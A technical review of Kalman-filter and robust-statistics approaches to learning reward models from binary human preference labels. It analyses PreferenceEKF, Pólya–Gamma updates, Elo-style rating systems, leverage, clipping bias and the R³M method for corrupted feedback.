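Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, extends the Kalman filter to labels and categories by setting the noise variance to the variance of the label under the current prediction. For a choice between two outputs, this is the Bernoulli update. He shows that one can write the same step in another form:

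Σ_new⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + p(1 − p) g gᵀ,  m_new = m + Σ_new g (y − p).

Since g(y − p) is the negative gradient of the logistic loss, the filter performs gradient descent with the matrix Σ_new in place of the usual fixed scalar learning rate. The term p(1 − p) g gᵀ is the label's Fisher information, which measures how well the label can be expected to distinguish nearby parameter values.

Natural-gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the average Fisher information, so that learning does not depend on the units of the parameters. Ollivier proves that if the parameters are constant and Q is zero, the extended Kalman filter and online natural-gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/(t + 1) give the same estimates after every observation. A later paper, *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (2019),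 covers states that change over time.

The result also covers the constant-noise update. A constant V corresponds to normal noise, so the filter descends the squared error (y − p)² instead of the logistic loss. The update has the extra factor p(1 − p) because the squared error flattens out when a confident prediction is wrong.

Ollivier's theorem also relates the learning rate to the filter's memory. A rate of 1/(t + 1) gives every past label equal weight, but he warns that it is often too slow in practice, especially from a poor starting point. The usual remedy is to reduce the weight of older labels by dividing Σ by 1 − λ before each new one. A constant learning rate η corresponds to λ = η. With a rate of 0.01, each new label reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, which gives the filter an effective memory of about a hundred labels.

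### PreferenceEKF

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies the constant-noise update to reward models for simulated robots. Its method, PreferenceEKF, is the closest published precedent for applying a filter to human preferences, but it does not clip innovations or otherwise treat outliers specially.

The reward models are networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which have a few thousand weights. To keep the covariance small, the filter works in a subspace of 200 dimensions:

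θ = A u + θ*.

Here u is the hidden state with 200 entries, and A and θ* are fixed. To find A and θ*, Zhou and Biyik train the network by gradient descent on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps and save the weights at 200 of those steps. A singular value decomposition of the saved weights gives the directions in A, and the last set of weights becomes θ*. The filter then updates u after each label, recomputing the tangent five times, without revisiting earlier labels. It cannot learn anything that requires changing the weights outside the subspace.

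Zhou and Biyik also use the filter's covariance to choose which comparisons to have labelled. They sample 100 reward models from the current belief and select the comparison whose label they expect to be most informative about the parameters.

The researchers tested the method on 12 datasets of simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each comparison showed two segments of 50 time steps, and they generated its label from the true rewards. Each method started with eight labels and received 60 more. The researchers measured how much probability each reward model assigned to the labels of unseen comparisons, and how quickly this improved as labels arrived. The table gives PreferenceEKF's lead in the normalised area under that learning curve when each method chose its own comparisons.

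| Compared with | How the method represents uncertainty | Lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.05 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | One network with random weights masked out | 0.25 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | A normal distribution fitted around the trained network | 0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Last-layer MCMC | Random samples of the last layer's weights | 0.01 | 0.064 |

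PreferenceEKF was thus about as good as last-layer MCMC and better than the rest. It took 12 minutes, compared with 780 for last-layer MCMC and 355 for the Laplace approximation, and was roughly five times as fast as the ensemble. The baselines are slow because they reprocess all past labels after each new one. When Zhou and Biyik cut the baselines' computing budget to match the filter's, the three methods that rely on gradient descent failed to learn the preferences.

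Choosing the questions helped PreferenceEKF little, if at all. It scored 0.01 higher than the same filter with random questions (p = 0.077). Of the five methods, it had the lowest expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, and the second-best Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities. The calibration comparison covers one task and three random seeds. Robot policies trained on the different methods' rewards performed about equally well, even though some of the reward models were better.

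### Label errors and noise settings in PreferenceEKF

Zhou and Biyik chose V = 0.07 to account for label error, estimating that about 5–10% of labels in each task are flipped. A label that is wrong with probability 0.07 has a variance of 0.065, so their choice is about right for a comparison with an obvious answer. It is too small for a close comparison, where the variance under the Bradley–Terry model is 0.25.

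Elsewhere they report that 5–15% of labels were mistaken and attribute this to the temperature they used when drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry model. These mistakes fall mainly on pairs with similar rewards, and the model already accounts for them. Careless or hostile raters can also get obvious cases wrong. The experiments did not vary the share of wrong labels or include a robust update, so they provide little evidence about outliers.

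Performance was sensitive to all the noise settings. A large initial covariance with a small V produced strong updates, and the test likelihood rose for a few labels before falling steadily. The opposite combination produced almost no learning. The drift matrix Q had 0.0001 on its diagonal. Much larger values prevented learning, and tiny ones made the computation unstable. With streaming feedback, increasing V to protect against bad labels also slows learning from good ones.

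No method predicted held-out choices well when tested on existing labels from real crowd-sourced annotators, and none gained from choosing its questions. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a normal distribution cannot represent because it has only one peak. They designed PreferenceEKF for a single annotator and leave groups to future work. Careless labelling could also have contributed, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

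### Pólya–Gamma updates

A logistic probability can also be fitted into a Kalman filter without using a tangent. Nicholas Polson and colleagues showed in 2013 that the likelihood of a label is a weighted average of bell-shaped functions of z, each with its own precision ω. The weights come from a distribution they named Pólya–Gamma. If ω were known, a label would act exactly like a normally distributed measurement of z with value (y − ½)/ω and variance 1/ω.

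Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, replace the unknown ω with its expected value at the current prediction. For one label this is

ω = tanh(|z|/2) / (2|z|),

which tends to ¼ as z approaches zero. Putting it into the Kalman formulas and simplifying gives

m_new = m + Σg (y − p) / (1 + ω gᵀΣg).

This is the Bernoulli update with ω in place of p(1 − p). The two are equal at z = 0, but ω falls much more slowly as the prediction becomes more confident. At z = 2, ω is 0.19 and p(1 − p) is 0.105. At z = 6, they are 0.083 and 0.0025. The Pólya–Gamma step is therefore never longer than the Bernoulli step, and it is noticeably shorter when the prediction is confident but gᵀΣg is large.

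FADE schedules prompts for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check; it does not learn human preferences. A prompt is useful in this setting only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The filter predicts the success rate of each prompt from a vector of 32 skills and a difficulty score. The skills change quickly as the language model learns, while the difficulty scores hardly change. The filter updates its skill estimates from each batch of 256 prompts, which also changes its predictions for prompts the model has not tried recently.

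Duncun and colleagues argue that the fall in ω stops lucky or unlucky results on very easy or very hard prompts from destabilising the skill estimates. The simplified formula does not support this. As ω falls, the artificial measurement (y − ½)/ω grows, and these changes cancel in the numerator. A surprising result therefore keeps its full innovation y − p, and the smaller ω in the denominator makes the step larger.

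Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, also filter success rates to select prompts. They convert the observed rate to a logit, the inverse of σ, and run a separate one-dimensional Kalman filter for each prompt. The drift variance is proportional to the size of the language model's last update, so uncertainty grows faster when the model changes more. A reward model's filter could set its drift variance the same way, but it could not use the logit conversion on single labels, because the logit of 0 or 1 is infinite. The method needs several results for the same prompt.

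### Rating systems as a precedent

Game organisers used filters to update ratings from comparisons long before RLHF. The Elo system for chess changes a player's rating by a constant times y − p after each game. Mark Glickman's Glicko system adds a measure of uncertainty. According to *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021), Glicko models each player's skill as a random walk, predicts results with the Bradley–Terry model, and increases the variance in proportion to the time since the last update.

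A rating system is a reward model with a separate parameter for each output. The gradient g is then 1 for player A, −1 for player B and 0 for everyone else. If the two ratings have independent errors with variances a and b, the Bernoulli update raises A's rating by

a(y − p) / (1 + p(1 − p)(a + b))

and lowers B's by the same expression with b in place of the first a. The less certain rating moves further. In a neural reward model, the outputs share parameters, so a label about one pair also changes the scores of outputs that nobody has compared.

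Ebtekar and Liu's own system, Elo-MMR, rates players in contests with up to thousands of participants. It first estimates each player's performance from the ranking, then combines that estimate with the player's history. Elo-MMR assumes that performances follow a logistic distribution around a player's true skill, instead of a normal one. The pull of a performance at distance d from the rating is therefore proportional to tanh(πd/(√12 β)), where β is the standard deviation of performances. This pull levels off as d grows, much as it does with Huber clipping.

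Their theorem gives the largest change that one result can cause, however extreme:

maximum change ≤ π β₀² / (√3 β).

Here β₀ is the standard deviation of the normal part of the belief about the player. The proof divides the maximum pull, π/(√3 β), by the smallest resistance from the existing belief, 1/β₀². For example, the limit is about 91 points when β₀ = 100 and β = 200 rating points. The actual limit is lower for players with consistent records. TrueSkill and Codeforces allow unlimited changes, while TopCoder cuts off any change above a cap that falls with experience.

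This protection did not reduce accuracy. On more than a thousand Codeforces contests, Elo-MMR predicted 78.6% of pairwise results correctly, and the version with normally distributed performances predicted 78.5%. On TopCoder the figures were 73.1% and 73.0%, and on two smaller datasets there was no difference. The data contained no deliberate contamination, so these results do not show how well the cap protects against it. The theorem also does not transfer directly to reward models, because a performance in a large contest can be arbitrarily extreme, whereas a single comparison has only two possible results.

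People can also exploit an adaptive gain, as they have in rating systems. Glicko-2 and TopCoder both track how erratic a player's results are and make larger rating changes for erratic players. Players in TopCoder competitions and the video game Pokémon Go discovered that they could lose on purpose to increase this volatility, then play honestly and end up with a higher rating than if they had played honestly throughout. Ebtekar and Liu prove that this strategy can't work in Elo-MMR, because a better result in any past contest never lowers a player's current rating. A filter for human feedback that raises its gain after surprising labels could be open to similar manipulation.

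### Scaling up to language models

Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their approach will work for reward models built on large foundation models. The main obstacle is the covariance matrix, which has D² entries for D parameters. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up about 200 exabytes at four bytes per entry.

Filtering only the last layer avoids this, because with 4,096 weights the matrix takes 67 megabytes. The rest of the network then supplies fixed features, as in the linear reward model of Li and colleagues, so only σ has to be linearised. But the filter cannot correct features that fail to capture what people care about.

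An intermediate solution is HiLoFi, from *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025). It keeps a full covariance for the last layer and approximates the hidden layers' covariance as CᵀC, where C has only a few rows. After each observation, it keeps only the directions with the most variance. It updates all the weights without storing any data. A version with one low-rank matrix for the whole network performed worse. Even with this approximation, a C with 20 rows for a model of 7 billion parameters would hold 140 billion numbers, twenty times as many as the model. The experiments cover sequential decision problems and Bayesian optimisation, not reward models. Duran-Martin tested related subspace and low-rank filters on a convolutional network that classified a stream of clothing images.

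Language-model training also processes labels in batches, and the information form of the Bernoulli update extends easily to them. The filter adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) gᵢgᵢᵀ to Σ⁻¹ for every label i in the batch, inverts the result to get Σ_new, and moves the parameters by Σ_new times the sum of gᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) over the batch.

The filter computes every prediction in a batch from the same earlier estimate, so a wrong label cannot distort the innovations of the other labels in its batch. But the filter then adds the innovations together, and each label's contribution cannot be recovered from the sum. A rule that limits the influence of individual labels therefore has to be applied to each innovation before they are added, which requires a separate gradient for every comparison.

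## What does clipping change when a label is only "A" or "B"?

Robust filters guard against measurements that are extremely far from the prediction, which a preference label can never be. The label y is 0 or 1 and the prediction p lies between them, so the innovation y − p always lies between −1 and 1. Clipping it at a threshold of 1 or more therefore has no effect, and even a plain filter limits what the label itself can contribute.

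The gain has no such limit. It depends on which two outputs the person compared and how uncertain the filter is about them. Some comparisons can therefore move the estimate much further than others, whichever label they receive, an effect statisticians call leverage.

### The effect of one wrong label

Suppose the filter's variance for the reward difference, gᵀΣg, is 1, and the person picks B. The two updates derived earlier then change the reward difference z by

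constant noise: −p²(1 − p) / (V + p²(1 − p)²)

Bernoulli: −p / (1 + p(1 − p)).

With V = 0.07, the value used in PreferenceEKF, the changes are:

| Predicted probability of A | Constant noise | Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.94 | −0.40 |
| 75% | −1.34 | −0.63 |
| 90% | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| 99% | −0.14 | −0.98 |
| 99.9% | −0.01 | −1.00 |

The Bernoulli step grows as the label becomes more surprising. The constant-noise step is largest at a prediction of about 78% and then falls towards zero, much like a redescending rule. So even without a robust method, the choice of noise model determines which errors have the most influence. Zhou and Biyik note that their gain vanishes on confident predictions, though they do not present this as a defence against outliers. Their filter enters each label as two numbers, one for each output, which has the same effect as halving V. The pattern stays the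 same, with steps of −1.28 at 50% and −0.28 at 99%.

Constant noise works well if raters sometimes get obvious comparisons wrong and the model is right about them, but badly if the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 99% but people always choose B. Starting from a variance of 1 and with no drift, the Bernoulli filter lowers z from 4.60 to 0.58 after five labels, while the constant-noise filter lowers it only to 3.62. The Bernoulli filter brings z below zero after seven labels, and the constant-noise filter after ten.

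### Clipping below 1

A threshold c below 1 changes the update. When the label is B, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^z), and its slope is p. Clipping stops the slope from rising above c, so the loss follows the usual curve until p = c and then continues as a straight line. With c = 0.5, the line begins at z = 0.

For numerical measurements, Huber clipping replaces the parabola of the squared loss with a straight line for large errors, which limits an outlier's otherwise unlimited influence on the update. With A/B labels, the logistic loss is already almost straight when a label strongly contradicts the prediction, and its slope approaches 1 but never exceeds it. Clipping the slope at 0.5 therefore at most halves the influence of a wrong label.

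This modest protection has a price on clean data. Suppose people really prefer A 90% of the time, and every label is honest. The clipped update settles where the pulls of the two labels balance:

0.9 × (1 − p) = 0.1 × 0.5.

The solution is p = 0.944, so the reward difference grows from 2.20 to 2.83. More data does not correct this, because the update converges to this value. Clipping does not bias a measurement with normal noise, because it cuts both tails equally. Here, nine labels in ten have an innovation of about 0.1 and the tenth has an innovation of about −0.9, and clipping reduces the size of only the tenth.

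With c = 0.5, clipping changes the odds in favour of the preferred output from o to 2o − 1. A true preference of 60% becomes 67%, and one of 99% becomes 99.5%. Small reward differences roughly double, while large ones grow by about 0.69, so a user can't undo the distortion by rescaling the scores. Clipping can also make the comparisons inconsistent with one another. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. The true reward differences are 2.20 for each of these pairs and 4.39 for A against C. Fitting each pair separately with clipping gives 2.83, 2.83 and 5.08. No three scores can match all of these differences, because the first two add up to 5.67, so the fitted scores depend on how often each pair comes up.

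Thresholds below 0.5 are worse. With c = 0.2, the update is clipped for either label whenever the prediction is between 20% and 80%. Every update in that range has the same size, and only its direction depends on the label. If the true preference for A is 51%, the prediction therefore settles at 81%.

### The centring term

The usual remedy is to subtract the average that the clipped innovation would have if the model were right. For p above c, and c of at least 0.5, this centring term is

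a(p) = (1 − p)(p − c).

At p = 0.9 and c = 0.5 it equals 0.04:

| Label | Plain innovation | Clipped | Clipped and centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (90% of labels) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| B (10% of labels) | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.54 |
| Average | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The average is zero again, so the update correctly settles at 90%. But the last column is just the first multiplied by 0.6. In general, the centred innovation for p above c is (1 − p + c)(y − p).

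The same thing happens with any other rule. A label has two possible values, so a rule assigns one number to A and another to B. If their average is zero when A has probability p, the numbers must be k(1 − p) and −kp for some factor k, which may depend on the comparison and the model but not on the label. An update that is unbiased on clean data can therefore give a whole comparison less weight, but it cannot discount a label that contradicts the model's prediction more than one that agrees with it.

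A filter that gives surprising labels less weight than expected ones will overestimate the strength of people's preferences when the labels are honest. A filter without this bias can only weight each comparison as a whole, whichever label it receives. It is sensible to give less weight to comparisons where the model is confident, because their labels carry little information and the wrong ones cause large errors. At p = 0.99, a label carries only about 4% of the Fisher information of a label on a tied pair, yet a wrong label has an innovation about twice as large as any label on the tied pair.

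Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Just Identified Indirect Inference Estimator*, explain that the correction terms needed to centre many robust estimators generally have no closed form, even in simple regression models, and that omitting them makes the estimator inconsistent. They propose keeping the simple, biased estimator and searching for the parameter value at which simulated data would produce the same biased estimate. In the example above, a clipped estimate with odds of 17 would be corrected to the true odds of 9. This search needs repeated simulation and refitting, which is awkward with streaming data. It is unnecessary for a binary label, because the centring term is then a sum of two products.

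### Leverage

Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, identifies two things that can mislead maximum likelihood in logistic regression. One is misclassified responses, and the other is extreme data points in the design space, which for a reward model means comparisons with unusual features. The two are most harmful together. For a linear reward model, the influence function of one comparison is

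IF = M⁻¹ g (y − p),

where g is the feature difference and M is the average Fisher information. The factor y − p cannot exceed 1 in size, but g can be as long as the features allow.

If the label agrees with a confident prediction, a long g does no harm, because y − p shrinks much faster than g grows. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) shows that, in a model with two features, the influence of these "good" leverage points falls to zero even under maximum likelihood. At "bad" leverage points, the label contradicts the prediction, so |y − p| stays close to 1 and the influence grows in proportion to the length of g.

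A classic dataset of 33 leukaemia patients contains such a point. *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models* (2014) fits a model that uses white blood cell count and one other marker to predict whether a patient survives at least 52 weeks. The fifteenth patient survived for a long time despite a count of 100,000. The paper compares maximum likelihood with estimates that minimise the density power divergence, a robust alternative with a tuning parameter α. When α was at least 0.3, removing this patient hardly changed the estimates, and they were close to the maximum likelihood estimates computed without the patient.

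Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The breakdown behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator*, prove that adding severe outliers (bad leverage points) to the data drives the fitted weights in logistic regression to zero, never to infinity. A large weight would give an extreme contradicting point an enormous loss, so minimising the loss makes the weight small.

An invented example shows how little this takes. A reward model has one feature. In 100 comparisons, A exceeds B by 1 on that feature, and people pick A in 90 of them. The fitted weight is then 2.20. We add one comparison with a larger feature difference, in which the person picks B:

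| Feature difference in the added comparison | Maximum likelihood | Innovation clipped at 0.5 | Added comparison weighted by 1/difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.73 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.09 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.09 |

A contradicting label on an ordinary comparison has little effect on the model, but the same label on an extreme comparison can erase what the model learned from the other hundred comparisons. Clipping the innovation only delays this collapse. Reducing the weight of the extreme comparison prevents it, and Croux and colleagues likewise recommend a weighted form of maximum likelihood.

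A collapse towards zero is easy to miss because small weights do not look like an error. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) reports this effect in a dataset with one relevant feature and 999 irrelevant ones, using the lasso, a method that sets small weights to zero. As the researchers added five and then ten outliers, the weight of the relevant feature became hard to distinguish from the noise. In a reward model with thousands of features, a few bad comparisons could similarly hide a quality that people care about.

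A Kalman filter has some protection against leverage that batch maximum likelihood lacks. For a given prediction p, a longer g increases the numerator of the update but increases the denominator even more in the end. Maximising the Bernoulli step over all possible comparisons shows that a label for B can shift any reward difference by at most

½ √(p / (1 − p))

of the filter's own standard deviation for that difference. The limit is 0.5 standard deviations for a tied pair, 1.5 at a prediction of 90% and 5 at 99%, so it disappears as predictions become more confident. The corresponding limit for constant noise is 1/(2√V), or 1.9 standard deviations when V = 0.07, and it holds for every prediction. In this sense the constant-noise filter already has bounded influence, although a standard deviation can itself be large early in training.

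The main danger for the Bernoulli filter is a confident prediction about an unfamiliar comparison. Suppose z is 4.60, so that p = 0.99, but its variance is 10. A single label for B lowers z by 9.0, to −4.4, and the model now predicts B with a probability of almost 99%. Most of this drop is an artefact of following the tangent, which is nearly flat at 99%, over a long distance. With the exact logistic loss and the same prior, the best estimate of z is −0.12, and the Pólya–Gamma update gives −0.20. Clipping the innovation at 0.5 halves the step and leaves z at about 0.05. A better approximation removes nearly as much of the damage here as clipping does, without exaggerating people's preferences on clean data.

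### Bounded-influence logistic regression

Boente, He and Zhou (2007) describe two ways an observation can gain a large influence on such models. It can have a large Pearson residual, which is y − p divided by its standard deviation, or its features can be outliers. Among the procedures that control both, they cite the bounded-influence estimators for logistic regression that Leonard Stefanski, Raymond Carroll and David Ruppert studied in 1986. Künsch, Stefanski and Carroll followed up in 1989 with *Conditionally Unbiased Bounded Influence Estimation in General Regression Models*.

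These estimators limit the whole contribution of an observation, (y − p)g, not just the residual, y − p. They clip the residual at a lower threshold when the feature difference is longer. "Conditionally unbiased" means that a centring term makes the average contribution zero for each feature difference. The method is still in use, and the software package *robcbi* (Marazzi, 2023) implements it for binary and count data.

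The rLS filter uses nearly the same idea. It clips the correction rather than the innovation, so it limits the effect of high-leverage observations as well as surprising ones. It has no centring term, which it doesn't need when the noise is symmetric, but with preference labels it would have the bias calculated above.

Another group of methods limits the loss. The logistic loss of a single label, which statisticians call its deviance, can be arbitrarily large. According to *Robust estimation for functional logistic regression models* (2023), Bianco and Yohai proposed consistent estimators with a bounded deviance in 1996, and Croux and Haesbroeck added weights in 2003 to bound the influence. Without the weights, the estimator's influence function is unbounded, as Croux and Haesbroeck had shown (*Penalized robust estimators in logistic regression with applications to sparse models*, 2019).

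A bounded loss doesn't limit the influence of every extreme comparison, because it depends only on z, which can be near zero even when g is very long. For example, two answers might be equally good, one short and accurate and the other long and thorough. The model predicts a tie, so neither label is surprising and the bounded loss doesn't reduce the influence of either, yet either one would greatly change the weights for length and accuracy. Only down-weighting comparisons based on the features themselves can limit this change.

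The same paper notes that least squares, which minimises the sum of (y − p)², belongs to the Bianco–Yohai family. The constant-noise filter takes descent steps on this loss, so it is a recursive version of a known robust estimator, with the centring already included. In terms of the factor k, it weights each comparison by p(1 − p). In batch form, it shares that estimator's weakness on tied pairs with long feature differences.

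Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, argue that weights should depend on the label. They criticise an older method that assumes a constant mislabelling rate η, because its weights fall with the size of z and so downweight correctly labelled observations too. Their γ-logistic regression multiplies each residual by a weight that is small only when the label and the prediction disagree. Unlike the density power divergence, it needs no separate centring term.

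The contrast is smaller than these weights suggest. The residual in γ-logistic regression uses a sharpened prediction, σ((γ + 1)z), in place of p, and multiplying it by the weight gives k(y − p) again, with the same k for both labels. For γ = 1, k is 0.71 on a tied pair and 0.12 at a prediction of 90%. The update must have this form because the method is unbiased on clean data.

The older method does treat the two labels differently, because it replaces p with the probability that the recorded label is A, (1 − η)p + η(1 − p). At p = 0.99 and η = 0.05, this is 0.941. A label for B then has 16 times as much influence as a label for A, compared with 99 times in ordinary logistic regression. The method is biased whenever the true error rate differs from η, and Hung and colleagues rightly stress this sensitivity.

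### WoLF with a binary label

WoLF's robustness theorem has little relevance to preference labels. The proof that the ordinary filter fails relies on an error that can grow without limit, but a wrong preference label differs from the right one by exactly 1, so that part of the proof does not apply.

The positive half of the theorem holds trivially. If y can only be 0 or 1, W and W²‖y‖ are bounded even for the plain filter, which has W = 1. For the Bernoulli update, the posterior influence function works out as

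PIF = gᵀΣg / (2(1 + p(1 − p) gᵀΣg)).

With a variance of 1, this is 0.40 for a tied pair and 0.50 when the prediction is 99%. It is finite for any one comparison, but unbounded across comparisons if predictions can be arbitrarily confident. The theorem holds the comparison fixed, so it does not cover leverage.

Duran-Martin and colleagues extend the algorithm to binary data in an appendix by adding the weight W² to the Bernoulli update. But they leave the choice of W for such data to future work, and the weights they use for real-valued measurements are not well suited to binary data.

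The smooth weight, applied to the raw innovation y − p, depends on the label, so it must bias the estimate. With c = 0.5 and a small gain, the estimate settles at 97.7% when the true preference is 90%, and at 84% when it is 60%. Clipping at the same threshold produces much less bias.

The hard cut-off has a different problem, which is that it can discard every label for one option. It compares the standardised error with a limit. For a label that contradicts the prediction, this error is √(p/(1 − p)), which is 3 at a prediction of 90% and 9.9 at 99%. With a limit of 5, the filter discards every label for B once the model gives A a probability above 96.2%. It still uses the labels for A, so z keeps rising however many people choose B. If the true preference for A is 97%, honest labels are enough to take the model past this point. A filter for real-valued measurements can also lock on to a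 wrong value, but the measurements it accepts still hold the estimate in place, whereas the accepted labels here all push z upwards.

### Bounded influence and misclassified labels

A binary label has only two possible values, so every estimator's influence function is bounded in the label. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* notes that its influence functions are bounded in the response for maximum likelihood as well as for the robust alternatives, and therefore do not clearly show how much damage misclassification does.

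The influence function also describes the effect of a tiny share of bad data, whereas mislabelling does harm when many labels are wrong. Each wrong label has a limited pull, but if 5% of labels are wrong, their total pull grows in proportion to the dataset, so the error never averages out. Suppose people prefer A to B 99% of the time and 5% of the labels are flipped at random. The recorded share for A is then 94.1%, and maximum likelihood converges to a reward difference of 2.77 instead of 4.60, even though no single label is extreme.

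Label errors that cluster in one region can cause more misclassification as well as shrink the estimates. In *A new robust approach for the polytomous logistic regression model*, Castilla (2024) used records of 145 adults classed as normal, chemical diabetic or overt diabetic. A model fitted by maximum likelihood to two measurements misclassified nine people. After Castilla relabelled 14 people with overt diabetes as normal, the refitted model misclassified 29 people, judged against the original labels.

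## Is a wrong label an additive outlier?

An additive outlier is a gross error added to a true measurement. Whether a wrong preference label counts as one depends on where the error enters. The error could change the label after the person has chosen, replace the choice with something unrelated, or shift the reward difference the choice depends on. Each case leads to a different update.

### Three places for the error

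If the error acts on the label, the recorded label is y + e. A flip turns 1 into 0 or 0 into 1, so

e = 1 − 2y.

This error always has size 1 and opposes the true label, whereas the gross error of filtering theory can have any size and is independent of the signal. An independent error with a mean of zero averages out over a long stream, but random flips keep pulling the estimates towards a tie. If labels are coded as +1 and −1, a flip multiplies the label by −1 rather than adding an error to it. PreferenceEKF nevertheless treats the error as additive, since it models a label as the Bradley–Terry probability plus normal noise.

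Replacement fits careless mistakes better. Suppose a rater ignores the question 10% of the time and tosses a coin instead. Half of those answers are right by chance, so 5% of all labels are wrong. Hung and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let η₀ be the chance that a true B is recorded as A, and η₁ the chance that a true A is recorded as B. The recorded labels then look as if someone had replaced a share η₀ + η₁ of them with random draws that pick A with probability η₀/(η₀ + η₁). The result allows the rates to vary between comparisons, provided they add up to no more than 1.

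Random flips are therefore substitutive outliers if the flip rates do not depend on the reward difference. Ruckdeschel's theorem for a single update covers this case and supports clipping the correction. However, the theorem is only about minimising the error of one update, and over a long stream clipping exaggerates people's preferences.

The last possibility is an error δ in the reward difference, so that the person picks A with probability σ(z + δ). This is the closest match to an additive outlier, because δ can be of any size and independent of z. But the error only becomes a flip when it is large enough. At z = 2, the person picks A 88% of the time. An error of −1 lowers this to 73%, an error of −2 lowers it to 50%, and an error of −6 makes the person pick B 98% of the time. Moderate errors mostly affect close comparisons. At z = 6, an error of −2 only lowers the probability of picking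 A from 99.8% to 98.2%.

### R³M: a sparse error in the reward difference

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, build a method called R³M on this last model. They give every comparison its own δ and assume that nearly all of these are zero. Write u for the reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one, so that u is negative when the label contradicts the model, and count δ as positive when it favours the recorded choice. R³M then minimises

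−(1/n) Σ log σ(uᵢ + δᵢ) + λ Σ |δᵢ|

over the reward model and all n errors together. The second term is an ℓ1 penalty, as in the lasso, and it sets most of the δs to exactly zero.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the reward model fixed and finds the best δ for a comparison, which has a closed form:

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − u, 0}.

It then takes an ordinary gradient step on the reward model, with δ added to u. This costs almost nothing extra.

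The two steps combine into a familiar rule. The gradient with respect to u has size 1 − σ(u + δ). If δ is zero, this is 1 − σ(u), the size of the plain innovation. If δ is positive, then u + δ equals log(1/λ − 1), where σ is 1 − λ, so the gradient has size λ. In both cases

size of gradient = min(1 − σ(u), λ),

which is Huber clipping of the innovation at λ. The same equivalence holds in linear regression, where an ℓ1-penalised shift for each observation reproduces Huber's estimator. R³M therefore has the bias of uncentred clipping.

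### What the R³M theorem covers

Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses, written |S| and |A|. At most s of the n labels have an error, no error exceeds a constant C, and λ = 1/n. With high probability, the squared error of the estimated rewards is then at most

(4/γ²) (4s/n + C₀|S||A|/n),

where C₀ is a constant and γ depends on C and on the size of the rewards. If s is no larger than |S||A|, the error shrinks as fast as it would on clean data. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, however, s/n stays constant and so does the bound.

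The bound also depends on γ, and 1/γ grows exponentially with C. Reliably reversing a clear preference takes an error of about 6. With C = 6, the bound multiplies s/n by more than 2.6 million, even if all the true rewards are close to zero. So the theorem guarantees little about outright flips unless they are extremely rare.

The scaling of the penalty is a further problem. Because the objective averages the loss over n labels, raising one δ reduces the loss at a rate of (1 − σ(u + δ))/n, which is always less than 1/n. With λ = 1/n, the penalty rises at a rate of 1/n, so raising any δ increases the objective and every δ stays at zero. Read literally, the theorem therefore describes plain maximum likelihood. It shows that ordinary training tolerates a few wrong labels, which is plausible because each has limited influence, but it doesn't show that R³M does better or can identify the wrong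 labels.

The algorithm omits the factor 1/n, so the theorem's setting corresponds to λ = 1 in the algorithm, where clipping has no effect. The experiments used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.9, where the proof's condition on λ does not generally hold.

### How R³M performed

Bukharin and colleagues first experimented with three simulated robots. They generated labels from the true rewards, corrupted the labels in various ways, trained a reward model and then a control policy, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The test most relevant to outliers flipped the clearest comparisons in each batch of 64. The table gives the robot's return as a fraction of its return when trained on the true reward, with ordinary training before the slash and R³M after it.

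| Share of labels flipped | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.15 / 0.19 |
| 25% | 0.09 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R³M is ahead in all but one case, though usually by less than the variation between seeds, and it doesn't prevent the collapse at 25%. It also had an advantage in tuning. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best policy, and they tried nine times as many settings for R³M because they tested nine values of λ.

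Some of the largest gains came from data without outliers. In another test, the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model with all reward differences divided by a temperature, which makes choices more random but adds no gross errors. At a temperature of 2, R³M raised the return from 0.67 to 0.85 for Ant and from 0.41 to 0.65 for Hopper. The chosen λ was 0.1 for both, which clips every label that has a probability below 90% under the model, including most labels that agree with it. This makes the loss close to the hinge loss of support vector machines. Such a loss may suit these tasks for reasons unrelated to wrong labels, since a robot's policy can succeed even if the reward model greatly exaggerates small differences. Of the 27 values of λ chosen in the robot experiments, 15 were below 0.5.

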